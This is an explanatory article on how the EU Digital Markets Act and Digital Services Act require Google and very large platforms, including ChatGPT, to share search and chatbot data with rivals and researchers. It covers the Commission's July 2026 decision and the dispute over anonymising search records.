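# Access to search and chatbot data under the EU Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act

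## The two laws and the two kinds of access

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) are European Union laws from 2022 that put special duties on large online companies, including duties to share data. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to give rival search engines records of what people search for, which results they see and what they click on. Article 40 of the DSA requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers data for studying risks to society, such as harm to elections or to children. Both laws are slightly older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so how far they apply to chatbots that search the web has been a matter of interpretation. Regulators settled a good part of that question only in 2026.

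### What each law is for

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) is about competition. Article 1 gives its purpose as "contestable and fair markets" in the digital sector, meaning that newcomers should have a real chance against established companies and that large platforms should treat the businesses that depend on them reasonably. Its duties fall only on gatekeepers, which are companies designated by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. A gatekeeper must control an important route between businesses and users, have a significant impact on the EU market, and hold, or be expected to gain, an entrenched position. Companies above certain size thresholds count as gatekeepers unless they can show otherwise.

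The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper for particular services, which it names in its decision. Each must belong to one of the ten types of "core platform service" listed in the DMA, which include online search engines, web browsers, operating systems, social networks, cloud computing and virtual assistants. Google has to share search data under Article 6(11) because the Commission named Google Search in its decision. A gatekeeper designated only for an operating system would not have to share data with rival search engines under that article.

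The Commission enforces the DMA. National competition authorities may investigate a suspected breach on their own territory, but they must stop once the Commission opens proceedings. The Commission can fine a company for a breach. It can also adopt a specification decision, which sets out how a gatekeeper must comply with a duty without finding that it has broken the law. It adopted one for Google's search data on 16 July 2026.

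The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) is about safety and fundamental rights, and Article 1 gives its aim as a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment". The law has rules on illegal content, transparency and risk for online services of all sizes. The heaviest rules apply to very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs), which are services the Commission has designated after they reached 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, counts 28 of these services after the latest additions in August 2026. Many of the companies behind them are not American. In *Digital Services Act*, a regularly updated summary, the law professor Peers (2026) lists TikTok, Temu, Booking.com and Zalando alongside Google and Meta.

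Providers of these services must assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design or use of the service at least once a year. Article 34(1) lists the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate and public security. It also lists harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Research that uses data access under Article 40 must relate to at least one of these risks.

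Under the DSA, the Commission supervises VLOPs and VLOSEs, while national authorities supervise smaller services. However, a national authority decides on researchers' applications for non-public data from VLOPs and VLOSEs. This authority is the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the provider has its EU base. In Ireland, it is Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator.

### What ranking, query, click and view data are

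Article 6(11) covers "ranking, query, click and view data" from free and paid search, but the DMA defines only ranking. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company) gives examples of the other three.

A woman in Ghent types "bike repair open sunday" into Google on her phone. Those words are query data, and so are details attached to them, such as the language and the type of device. Google shows her ten results. Their web addresses are view data, and their positions, from first to tenth, are ranking data. She taps the first result, comes back after a few seconds, then taps the fourth and stays there. Her taps, and roughly how long she spent after each, are click data.

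Such records are useful mainly in large numbers. If most people who type similar words leave the first result at once and settle on the fourth, the fourth probably belongs higher up. A search engine with few users gets too few searches to make many such corrections, especially for unusual queries. According to the European Commission, Google has held more than 90% of the European market for decades. It uses the resulting data to improve its results, which helps it keep its users. Article 6(11) is meant to weaken this cycle by giving rivals access to the records after Google has anonymised them. It does not give them access to Google's algorithms.

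### The two duties compared

| | Article 6(11) DMA | Article 40 DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must share | A gatekeeper with a designated online search engine; in practice, Google | Providers of all VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| Who receives | Companies that offer online search engines, including chatbots with search functions | Vetted researchers, for non-public data; a wider group that includes non-profit bodies, for publicly accessible data |
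| Purpose | Helping competitors develop and improve their own search services | Research on systemic risks in the EU and, for vetted researchers, on how well providers reduce them |
| Which data | Ranking, query, click and view data, with users' personal data anonymised | Data that a specific research project needs; no fixed list |
| Who sets the terms | Google, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms and within the measures that the Commission specified in July 2026 | For non-public data, the Digital Services Coordinator, under rules made by the Commission; for public data, the researcher applies directly to the provider |
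| Maximum fine | 10% of worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

The 20% ceiling applies only if the Commission has already found the same or a similar breach, for the same service, within the previous eight years. The Commission can also impose daily penalties under either law to force a company to comply with a decision.

Article 6(11) gives a right of access only to companies "providing online search engines", so a university team that wants to know how Google ranks news about a war cannot use it to get the data. The team could not get the data from a rival search company either, because the European Commission's measures forbid recipients to disclose it to any third party. Article 40, in turn, excludes a search company that wants to improve its product, because researchers who apply under it must be independent of commercial interests.

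Before Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, independent research on systemic risks depended on voluntary schemes run by the platforms, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a research centre inside the Commission. Researchers now have two routes to data, which the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, sets out in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Under Article 40(12), they go directly to the company for data that is already publicly accessible on its service, such as public posts. Under Article 40(4), they apply to a Digital Services Coordinator for non-public data. If the Coordinator approves them as vetted researchers, it sends the company a reasoned request, which is a formal demand to give them the data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) contains the detailed procedure for this second route.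 The rights have so far worked less well in practice than in law, and *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reports significant legal, technical and organisational barriers.

Google Search falls under both laws, so Google could in principle have to share the records of the woman in Ghent under either one. Under the DMA, a rival search engine would get them in bulk and anonymised. Article 40 of the DSA requires vetted researchers to show that they can protect personal data, and it lets the Coordinator fit the form of access to the project. It has no general rule that data must be anonymous. A study of how individual users drift towards extreme content over several weeks might therefore be possible under the DSA, but it would be impossible with the DMA dataset, because Google has to remove search histories from it.

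### Two meanings of "audit"

The DSA also requires companies to commission audits, which are different from the tests that academics and journalists call audits. Under Article 37, each provider of a VLOP or VLOSE must undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) describes the auditor as an organisation that the provider "has contracted". To protect the auditor's independence, it may not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the preceding 12 months, its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same provider for more than ten consecutive years. The provider must give the auditor access to its data and premises.

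The auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the DSA and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the company has a month to explain what it will do about the recommendations or justify doing nothing. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, but may remove confidential material.

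In an outside audit, independent researchers test a service. They choose what to investigate and usually work without internal data. For example, they might ask a chatbot 500 questions about an election and count the false answers. An Article 37 auditor has far better access, but checks whether the company assesses and reduces its risks as the law requires. A company could therefore earn a "positive" opinion while its chatbot still made a fair number of mistakes about elections. Article 40 could give outside auditors some of the internal data they now lack.

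(The DMA decision of July 2026 adds a further set of audits, of the companies that receive Google's data. Those check how the recipients protect and use the data, and have nothing to do with the quality of anyone's search results.)

### How a chatbot searches the web

A chatbot such as ChatGPT is built around a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using patterns from a very large body of training text. The model has no information about events after its training ended, and it can get earlier facts wrong. Many chatbots therefore also have a search component.

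Suppose the woman in Ghent had asked a chatbot instead: "My chain snapped, can anyone fix it today?" The model's training data cannot show which shops are open this Sunday, so the model writes a search query, perhaps "bicycle repair Ghent Sunday opening hours". The search component runs the query against an index of web pages. The index may belong to the chatbot's provider or to another company. The system then adds passages from the retrieved pages to the model's input, alongside her question, and the model uses them to write an answer, often with links. Basing an answer on retrieved pages, and not only on what the model learned in training, is called grounding. For many other questions, the chatbot answers from the model alone, without searching.

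For the user, a chatbot that searches the web replaces much of what a search engine does, but it leaves different records. The model writes the query that reaches the index, and the user sees one composed answer instead of ten ranked links and may not click on anything. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) identified the legal difficulty as whether a service that "synthesises answers rather than returning indexed links" is an online search engine at all.

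### Three questions about chatbots

People often ask whether "the law" reaches chatbots. That runs together three questions, each with its own legal test.

A chatbot provider can receive Google's search data if the chatbot has a search function and the provider meets the conditions in the July 2026 decision. Google's plan for complying with Article 6(11) had excluded such chatbots. The European Commission objected, partly because it feared that Google's advantage in search would carry over to Google's chatbots. Recipients may use the data to improve their search systems, including the retrieval used for grounding, but may not train general-purpose AI models on it. These terms could still change. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google took the Commission to court in September and asked it to suspend the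 order.

A chatbot provider does not have to share its own data with rivals just because it receives data from Google. Article 6(11) binds only gatekeepers, so the Commission would first have to designate the provider as a gatekeeper and list its chatbot as a core platform service. A chatbot might fit the DMA's definition of a virtual assistant, but it is unclear whether listing it as one would be enough, because Article 6(11) covers only searches that people make on a gatekeeper's "online search engines".

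Whether ChatGPT must open its data to researchers depends on its designation under the DSA, regardless of gatekeeper status. On 31 August 2026, it became the first AI chatbot to fall under the DSA's stricter rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*), and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the case for access is strongest where it searches the web and weaker for conversations in which it never does. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect that many of the questions raised by the designation will be answered only once the Commission begins to supervise the service.

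## The search data Google must share under the Digital Markets Act

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give any company "providing online search engines" access, on request, to "ranking, query, click and view data in relation to free and paid search". The duty covers data that end users generate on the gatekeeper's own search engines, and the terms of access must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The gatekeeper must anonymise any query, click and view data that are personal data.

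Recital 61, in the preamble to the law, justifies the sharing requirement by describing a gatekeeper's access to these data as "an important barrier to entry and expansion", which rivals can overcome only if they get access too. Under the same recital, the gatekeeper should protect users from re-identification "without substantially degrading the quality or usefulness of the data". Recitals help courts to interpret the articles but create no duties of their own.

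Neither text lists the fields to be shared or sets a maximum delay or a price. According to the European Commission, Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024. For more than two years after that, Google and the Commission disagreed about what compliance meant.

### Google's first offer

Google opened its European Search Dataset Licensing Program on 6 March 2024, the day before the duty took effect. The Commission described the programme at length in its July 2026 decision, C(2026) 5091 final, in case DMA.100209. The marketing trade publication PPC Land reviewed the non-confidential text in detail, but its copy stops at page 298, about 40 pages before the end. Its account therefore omits the rules on suspending access and the Commission's reasoning on proportionality.

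Each row of Google's dataset listed a query, the country, the type of device and the number of times people had made the search. It also listed one result, its average rank, the number of times people had seen it and the number of times they had clicked on it. Google gave the web address for ordinary links, but only the type for anything else, such as a block of ads or a panel of facts. The dataset had no location finer than a country, and nothing on what users did apart from clicking. The full file for the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had about 30 billion rows a quarter.

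Google released these files quarterly, with a lag of one quarter. Licensees received searches made from 1 January to 31 March at about the end of June, when the data were on average 4.5 months old. A licence lasted three years at most.

The search for "bike repair open sunday" from the previous section might well have been missing from the data Google shared. Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, and its privacy thresholds removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries. If the query had been included, a rival would have learned how often people in Belgium clicked on the first and fourth results, but not that someone who clicked on the first came back after a few seconds.

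PPC Land reports that by the time of the decision, the programme had one licensee, which had bought only a sample. The Commission took this as evidence that the offer did not achieve what Article 6(11) requires, since many rival search engines had shown interest. Some of them may have been waiting for the Commission to get them better terms. But the full file cost about €1.6 million to €9.9 million a quarter and lacked nearly all the unusual queries, so the poor take-up is not very surprising.

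### From talks to a decision

In December 2023, before the duty applied, the Commission told Google that its plan needed improvement, and in September 2024 it asked for significant changes. In March 2025 the Commission requested one week of Irish search data so it could itself test Google's anonymisation. Google gave it effective access in July. The Commission found inconsistencies in the data, and Google sent a new version in September. In the decision, the Commission complains that Google often gave "delayed and incomplete replies".

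On 27 January 2026, the European Commission opened specification proceedings, which are limited to six months and cannot lead to a fine. The Commission says two years of talks had shown that this was the fastest way to get a usable dataset.

The European Commission sent Google draft measures on 16 April and published them for comment. On its consultation page, it asked, among other things, whether anything was missing and whether Google could meet the proposed deadlines (European Commission, 2026). It had received more than 140 contributions when the consultation closed on 1 May. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, sent its comments four days later. In the covering letter, the board's chair, Talus (2026), encouraged the Commission to adopt its suggestions.

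Google replied to the draft on 18 May. On 27 May, it asked the Commission to take anonymisation out of the proceedings because too little time remained to develop sound measures. In June, it proposed 60 days of further development and 30 days of independent testing, after which the Commission would reopen the case to make the result binding. The Commission refused, saying that the DMA has no exception to the six-month limit and allows a case to be reopened only for reasons such as a material change in the facts. Google had a fair point about the time, since few people have tried to anonymise search records on this scale, but it had known since 2024 that the Commission objected to Google's method.

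The Commission adopted the decision on 16 July, 11 days before its deadline.

### The campaign around the consultation

Several pages of the decision concern Google's conduct during the consultation. According to PPC Land's account of those pages, Google asked more than 60 outside parties, including privacy academics, think tanks, advertisers and publishers, to take part. At least 15 of them received a one-page graphic warning that search data would be released "in the wild", with a QR code linking to the consultation page.

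At least 30 of those Google approached later made submissions or contacted the Commission, and most expressed views similar to Google's. Some sent Google their drafts before submitting them. At least 18 respondents had ties to Google, such as funding, membership or employment, at the time or in the previous two years. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

The Commission called the campaign material "partial, distorted and biased" because the material did not mention that the data would go only to search companies that are audited and bound by contract. The Commission says it still judged every contribution on its merits. Google argued that the Commission had asked leading questions and relied on "self-interested third parties", meaning companies that wanted the data.

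This is one side's account, and the Commission must have expected to defend it in court, but much of it rests on Google's written answers to the Commission, so the main facts are probably right. Google is also right that the search companies on the other side had plenty to gain.

### Parity

The Commission based the data requirements on a principle it calls parity. Google must share the ranking, query, click and view data it collects to improve its own search engine, as far as anonymisation and technical feasibility allow. For example, if Google records how long people hover over a link and uses that to improve its results, its rivals should get those times too.

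Google objected that Article 6(11) does not mention parity, while Article 6(5) on the fair ranking of services and Article 6(7) on interoperability do. It also argued that a parity requirement contradicts the article, because a company that has to anonymise its data cannot share the same data it uses itself.

Google objected more fundamentally that the measures amount to expropriation, because rivals could copy what its algorithms produce, use it to imitate the algorithms, and so profit from Google's investments. It argued that Article 6(11) is not clear or precise enough to justify this, and that the Commission was taking over the legislature's role.

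The Commission replied that the legislature had already made the choice. Article 6(11) lists the categories of data, and neither the article nor its recital limits sharing them, apart from requiring anonymisation. Partial access to those categories therefore "does not have a basis" in the law. The Commission added that Google keeps its algorithms and technology, and that recipients may not use the data to reproduce Google's results systematically.

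This seems a good answer to whether Google may hold back whole fields, but it is less convincing on imitation. The order of the links on millions of results pages is the output of Google's ranking algorithm, so a rival that trains its own ranking system on those pages will learn to order links somewhat as Google does. The legislature must have accepted some imitation when it put ranking data on the list. It is harder to tell from two sentences how much it accepted, and the EU courts may have to decide.

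### The required fields

The main fields are as follows, with the woman's search in Ghent as an example.

| Type of data | What Google must share | The search in Ghent |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The words as the user typed them and as the user or Google changed them, with the type and content of the change; the location, language and type of device | "bike repair open sunday", in English, on a phone, in the Ghent area |
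| View | Every unpaid web address that appeared on the results page, in any format and under any tab, including "Images"; the type of each result; other features of the page, such as suggested searches | The addresses of the ten links, and the fact that Google also showed, say, a block of ads |
| Click | The order and duration of clicks, and any return to the results page; how long the user viewed or hovered over each element; scrolling, swiping and expanding | The first link, with a quick return, then the fourth, with no return |
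| Ranking | The area of the page where each element stood, such as the top or the main column, and its place among the other elements there | The ten links in the main column, from first to tenth |

Google's first dataset had no separate record of changes to a query. If someone types "bike repiar" and Google corrects it, Google must now give rivals both versions, as long as the misspelling is common enough to pass the anonymisation rules. Rivals can use such pairs to improve their own spelling correction.

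The first dataset also lacked dwell time, the time a user spends looking at results after a search. Market participants told the Commission that this was important, rating it 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. It matters most when the results page itself contains the answer. Someone who looks up the height of the Eiffel Tower reads the number and leaves, so no click shows that the answer was useful. Google must share the dwell time or the raw data from which a rival can calculate it, but it can keep its method of interpreting the data secret.

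The biggest change may be that rivals get a record of each search, whereas the first dataset had only quarterly totals and averages. According to PPC Land, nearly all the companies interested in the data told the Commission that averages are far less useful than individual records for training a search system. An average rank of 3.2 could mean that a page was nearly always third, or that it was first for some people and tenth for others.

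A rival cannot normally link one search to another by the same person, except within what the Commission calls a mini-session, a group of up to three consecutive searches. If the woman had first typed "bike repair" and then "bike repair open sunday", Google would link the two because the second query contains all of the first. It would also link two searches if she had reached the second by clicking a suggestion. Rivals can learn from these groups how people refine a search that has not worked.

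Anonymisation makes the records less precise. For example, Google must delete queries with rare words and may give locations only as countries or as statistical regions of roughly 150,000 to 800,000 inhabitants. It must group the time users spend on a page or link into bands. Google must also remove searches and clicks by bots, using the same methods as in its ordinary business.

Google supplies search results to other websites, and the Commission accepted that Google does not have to share the data people generate there.

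### Ads without the advertisers' addresses

Google argued that paid results do not belong to its search service, and that sharing their web addresses would reveal who its advertising customers are and which of them had won the auctions for each keyword. The Commission rejected the first argument. Article 6(11) refers to "free and paid search", and the DMA's definition of a search result includes paid ones.

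A rival cannot sell Google's ads, but it can misread users' clicks if it does not know the ads were shown. The Commission gives the example of "odm", which can refer to hockey results or to original design manufacturers. Suppose 70% of users click a sponsored hockey link, 10% an ordinary hockey link and 20% an ordinary link about manufacturers. A rival that sees only the clicks on ordinary links would conclude that most users mean manufacturers, when 80% want hockey.

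Under the final measures, Google must share that an ad appeared, its position and how users interacted with it, but Google removes the ad's web address. Google initially proposed this, as PPC Land notes, and the Commission adopted it as part of anonymisation, without ruling on whether the addresses are trade secrets. This solves only part of the problem with "odm". The rival will see that 70% of users clicked on an ad, and should be wary of drawing conclusions from the rest, but it will not see that the ad was about hockey.

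The gap could affect a large share of the data, because the Commission estimates that ads account for around 70% of the first results page and of what users do there. The estimate is rough, since it comes from a discussion thread on a Google Ads support forum.

### Delay, delivery and duration

In its April draft, the Commission wanted Google to share data every day, almost in real time. Google argued that this had no legal basis and was technically impracticable. Under the final measures, the delay must be as close as technically feasible to the delay Google's own engineers work with, but at least seven days. The Commission says it set the minimum because Google needs time to process the records and then more days to anonymise them.

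Google must send the data in daily batches, each marked with its date. It must also tell the Commission how long the delay will be and show that it cannot be shorter. A one-week delay is a great improvement on four and a half months. It hardly matters for searches about bicycle repairs, but it matters a lot for breaking news, because most people will have stopped searching for the event by the time the data arrive.

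The Commission also dropped a requirement to build an interface through which rivals could fetch new data automatically. Google had warned that the interface would need new infrastructure and could open a way into its systems. Google must now deliver the data by the method it uses internally, as far as feasible.

Each recipient can choose how long it wants access, up to five years from the day the data first become available to it. Google had asked for a maximum of three years, and the European Commission had at first proposed a minimum of five. According to the Commission, the limit and the seven-day delay should encourage recipients to develop their own search technology. The limit applies to each company separately, so a search engine that joins in 2030 could receive data until 2035, provided that the Commission still lists Google Search as a core platform service. The Commission can also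 reconsider the limit if five years turns out to be too short.

### AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini

People now reach Google's search technology through several AI tools, and the decision treats them differently. AI Overviews are summaries written by a language model that Google shows on the ordinary results page. AI Mode is a part of Google Search that composes an answer and lets the user ask further questions. Gemini is Google's chatbot, which people can use without opening Google Search.

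Searches with AI Overviews were in Google's first dataset and remain in it. Google had left out AI Mode, which it must now add. Under the anonymisation rules, however, it has to share only the first query of each AI Mode session. If the woman in Ghent asks AI Mode who can mend a bicycle chain today and then asks which shop is open after four, a rival may receive the first question but not the second. Rivals will therefore see little of how people pursue a subject over several questions, which is where AI Mode differs most from ordinary search.

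Google argued that Gemini is a separate product and not an access point to Google Search. The Commission held that Gemini is an access point and so falls within Article 6(11) in principle, but it did not apply the July measures to Gemini. It wrote that the way Gemini processes queries internally "presents several specificities", and it left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks with Google. The Commission removed its description of these specificities from the published text as a business secret.

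Rivals cannot yet use the decision to get data from Gemini. This omission is notable because the Commission itself wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot have innovative language models, but that Google's chatbots are better at finding things on the web because of data from Google Search. Rival chatbots can now get some of those data. But if more people move from Google Search to Gemini, a growing share of the data will be in Gemini, which the measures do not yet cover.

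The Commission requires Google to include searches made with Google Lens and Circle to Search, which let people search with a photograph or part of their screen, in the dataset. Google replaces each image with a placeholder, so rivals will see the results and clicks but not the image.

### Deadlines and the court challenge

The European Commission gave Google until the end of August 2026 to publish a page explaining how to apply. Draft licences, test samples and cost estimates were due in September, the finished dataset in November, and the final price in January 2027. Google must start sharing the data that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. The Commission will evaluate the measures within two years of the decision and can reopen the case earlier if the facts change materially.

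Google challenged the data order at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg on 28 September, as Tuoi Tre News' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search-engine rivals* (2026) reports. On the same day it challenged a second decision from July, which requires it to open its Android operating system to rival AI services. Google publicly opposes the data order on privacy grounds. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said the company would have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymisation". "Search history" loosely describes the dataset, since the measures forbid Google to share anything longer than a mini-session of three queries, but the objection to the anonymisation is more serious.

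Google may well raise arguments beyond privacy in court. During the proceedings, it argued that the measures were an expropriation, and that the Commission had restricted its right of defence by refusing to give it the minutes of meetings with the data protection board. PPC Land interprets the Commission's long answers to these arguments as preparation for a lawsuit.

Challenging an EU decision does not automatically suspend it, so Google also asked the court for interim measures. A spokesperson told The News International that such measures are for cases with "a risk of serious harm", and Google believes that European users' privacy faces such a risk. The Commission maintains that its safeguards are robust. DuckDuckGo, a search company that supports the order, said that an appeal would only gain Google time.

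The original deadlines stand unless the court grants the request. It is unclear whether the court has ruled on it or whether Google finished the dataset in November.

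## When search data counts as anonymous

Google's rivals have the most to gain from data on rare searches, which are also the most likely to reveal who made them. Any search engine can answer a common query such as "capital of switzerland", but a query that nobody has typed before is much harder. About 15% of the queries Google sees each day are new, according to Ted in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. Ted, who blogs under that name, is an anonymisation consultant whom the Commission paid to help design its measures, so he knows the case well but is not neutral. PPC Land reports that 80 to 90% of the different queries typed into Google worldwide over 13 months come from only one user each.

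Many searches are also private. CIPL's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) includes a survey of about 3,000 people in six EU countries. Of those who had searched in the past month, 44% had looked up health or medical information and 27% financial information. Two-thirds of all respondents expected their search history to stay between them and the search company. Half thought that someone could probably trace anonymised search data back to them. (CIPL is a think tank that gets its money from a law firm and more than 85 member companies.)

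In 2006, the American internet company AOL released search logs in which it had replaced each user's identity with a pseudonym. All of one person's searches carried the same pseudonym, so anyone could read them together. One user had searched for numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper, a surname and a named housing development. Each search reveals little by itself, but the landscaper and the housing development suggest where the person lives, and the surname suggests a family. Anyone who works out the person's name also learns that they searched for numb fingers. Journalists identified individual users by reading their searches in sequence.

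Replacing names is therefore not enough. An anonymisation method has to stop people from linking one user's searches together and also deal with single searches that identify someone, such as a person's own name and address followed by the name of an illness.

### Two readings of the law

Under recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, information is anonymous if nobody could identify the person it relates to by means "reasonably likely" to be used, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Google and the Commission disagree about whose identity the DMA protects and whether contracts can help make data anonymous.

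Google says that the data must meet the full GDPR standard before it shares them. It interprets that standard as requiring that identification be practically impossible, and it submitted expert legal opinions from 2024 and 2026 in support. Its own method is meant to remove all personal data from the text of queries, including data about people other than the user.

The European Commission says Google only has to protect the identity of the person who made the search. In its example, if someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, Google must hide who searched for him but need not delete his name from the query. His name is still personal data, so a search engine that receives the query must handle it under the GDPR.

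The wording of the DMA partly supports both sides. Article 6(11) requires Google to anonymise "any" query, click and view data that are personal data, while recital 61 refers to protecting "the personal data of end users". CIPL points out that, under settled EU case law, a recital cannot narrow an article, which is a real difficulty for the Commission. However, a literal reading of the article would rule out nearly every search for a named person, however many people had made it. Google's own dataset would presumably fail that test too, because it would include searches for Mbappé, which far more than 30 people have made.

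The Commission relies on draft guidelines about the DMA and the GDPR, which it wrote with the European Data Protection Board. According to the draft, the aim of anonymisation is to protect the users who write the queries, not necessarily the people the queries mention. If several methods would make the data anonymous, the gatekeeper should choose the one that "preserves the most quality and usefulness of the data". It should alter the data by technical means and add organisational and contractual measures to address any remaining risk.

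The guidelines were still a draft when the Commission adopted its decision in July 2026, and one sentence in them seems hard to reconcile with that decision. *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, by Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, quotes the sentence, under which personal data about people other than the user should be "at a minimum pseudonymised". A query that still contains Mbappé's name does not appear to meet that requirement.

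Google argues that a recipient's contractual promises cannot make up for data that still identify people. It says users would lose their rights under the GDPR in exchange for the protection of a contract they never signed. The recipients are search companies that have their own data about many of the same people, and Google says they will inevitably combine the two sets of data. It adds that neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect a breach of the contract.

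In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice helped the Commission's case when it ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal data for every recipient. *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable*, a post on the competition law blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, concludes that the test is whether the particular recipient could realistically identify the user, given the technical, organisational and legal limits on that recipient. On that view, a licence that forbids re-identification and an auditor who checks compliance affect whether the data are anonymous. Google's point about detection still has some force, because a limit that nobody can enforce does not make identification much less likely.

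The Commission wants the technical measures to lower the risk to a "residual" level and the contracts to lower it further, to an "insignificant" one. It took its definition of residual risk from its outside experts. The risk is too high if an attacker can do any of the following:

- choose a particular person and, with significant probability, find some of that person's searches with high certainty;
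- choose a random record and, with significant probability, identify its author with high certainty;
- identify a large number of users with high certainty by fairly simple methods.

A dataset can still pass this test if a handful of its records are identifiable. Google wants identification to be practically impossible, so for Google even a handful matters. Much of the later argument about the tests comes from this difference.

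Several critics object to the Commission setting such a standard at all. Lison and colleagues argue that only data protection authorities, under the control of the courts, can apply the GDPR's definitions with the independence that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* welcomes many of the final safeguards but argues that the GDPR is the only standard available. It reasons that if the DMA could have a weaker standard, other EU laws could create their own whenever an economic interest seemed important enough.

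CIPL also wants a single standard, but one that allows some risk. It says that technical measures should be decisive, and that whatever balance the authorities accept for Google's data should then apply generally under the GDPR. Some of its member companies would presumably welcome that, since they could rely on contracts to help make their own data anonymous. The data protection board, which discussed the measures with the Commission four times in 2026, opened a consultation on new general guidelines on anonymisation eight days before the decision.

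The Commission seems to have the stronger argument about contracts, at least since the 2025 judgment. Its argument about other people's names relies more on the DMA's purpose than on its wording, and the EU courts may disagree.

### Whole queries or single words

Google's original method is a form of k-anonymity, a privacy model in which each released record must look the same as the records of at least k − 1 other people. Someone who knows that a person is in the group has at most a 1 in k chance of picking that person's record. Google requires that at least 30 signed-in users have typed the identical query, so k is 30 for the query text.

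Under a second threshold, Google gave figures for a link only if at least five signed-in users had seen it for that query in the same country and on the same type of device during the quarter. If fewer than five had, it combined the figures for different devices and then for different countries.

These thresholds removed nearly all unique queries but only 30 to 40% of total search volume, because popular queries account for so many searches. Slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) report losses of more than 99% of distinct queries and 42% of volume. The volume figure makes the dataset look more useful than it was, since rivals already have plenty of data on popular searches.

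The Commission instead tests the parts of a query, which it calls entities. A full name, an address or a phone number counts as one entity, and so does each remaining word. Each entity must have appeared in the searches of more than 50 signed-in users over 13 months. "Best climbing gym vienna 2026" might fail Google's test because few people have typed that exact string, but it would pass the Commission's because each word is common.

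The entity rule removes 10 to 20% of unique queries. Doubling the threshold to 100 users would raise that share by less than ten percentage points. The total loss is somewhat higher because the Commission also removes roughly the longest 5% of queries in each language and any records from groups that are too small.

| | Google's dataset since 2024 | Google's proposal of May 2026 | The Commission's final measures |
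|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the query text | At least 30 users typed the identical query | The same test, but a similar, more common query replaces one that fails | More than 50 users searched for each entity |
| Effect on unique queries | 90–100% removed | Fewer than 10% left in their original form over 13 months | 10–20% removed by the entity rule |
| Location | Country at most | Often nothing finer than the EEA | Region, or country if the group is too small |
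| Links between searches | None | None | Up to three searches |

### One search through the four steps

Suppose the woman in Ghent loses feeling in two fingers on long bicycle rides. On her phone, she searches in English for "numb fingers" and finds nothing helpful, so she types "numb fingers cycling physiotherapist ghent". Later that evening she searches for "single men ghent".

**Attribute removal.** Google deletes her account name, IP address, device identifier and the exact time of each search, but keeps the day. It also deletes details that could work as a fingerprint, such as the height of each result on her screen and its distance from the top of the page. Exact times are risky because other companies record them too. Researchers once re-identified people in a supposedly anonymous Netflix dataset by comparing when they had rated films with the dates of public ratings on IMDb, a film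 website.

Google also removes some results, including Google Maps directions to or from a user's home. It then shares the records in random order, so her three searches appear as separate records among everyone else's. Ted regards this as the most important protection. It also puts recipients at a disadvantage, since they can't learn from the whole evening's searches together, as Google can.

**Query suppression.** Every month, Google must build an allow list from 13 months of searches by signed-in users in the EEA. Software first looks for names, addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and similar items, then splits the rest into words. Each of these items and words counts as an entity. An entity that more than 50 users searched for goes on the list and stays there for five years. Google shares a query only if every entity in it is on the list. For example, all five words of "numb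 fingers cycling physiotherapist ghent" are almost certainly on the list.

The query must also be short enough. For each language, Google finds the length below which 95% of unique queries fall and deletes queries that are not shorter. Ted says the limit for English is between 50 and 75 characters, so her 42-character query passes. A very long query may be text accidentally pasted from a private document. But the rule would also delete a harmless 78-character query such as "numb fingers after cycling physiotherapist near korenmarkt ghent open saturday".

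If she had added the name of a physiotherapist whom 50 or fewer people had searched for, Google would have to delete the whole record, not just the name. The rule is meant to remove secrets such as passport numbers and private web addresses, but it also removes unusual typing errors. It is also slow to pick up new names. Lison and colleagues complained that the April draft, which updated the list weekly, would lose searches for anyone who became famous overnight until the next update. With monthly updates, rivals may go without those searches for longer.

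**Metadata groups.** Google checks how many signed-in users in that day's data share her language, region and type of device. If at least 1,000 of them used a phone to search in English in the Ghent region, the record keeps its region. If not, Google replaces the region with Belgium and counts again. If the group is still too small, Google deletes the record. Google also sorts the time she spent looking at or hovering over each result into one of five bands.

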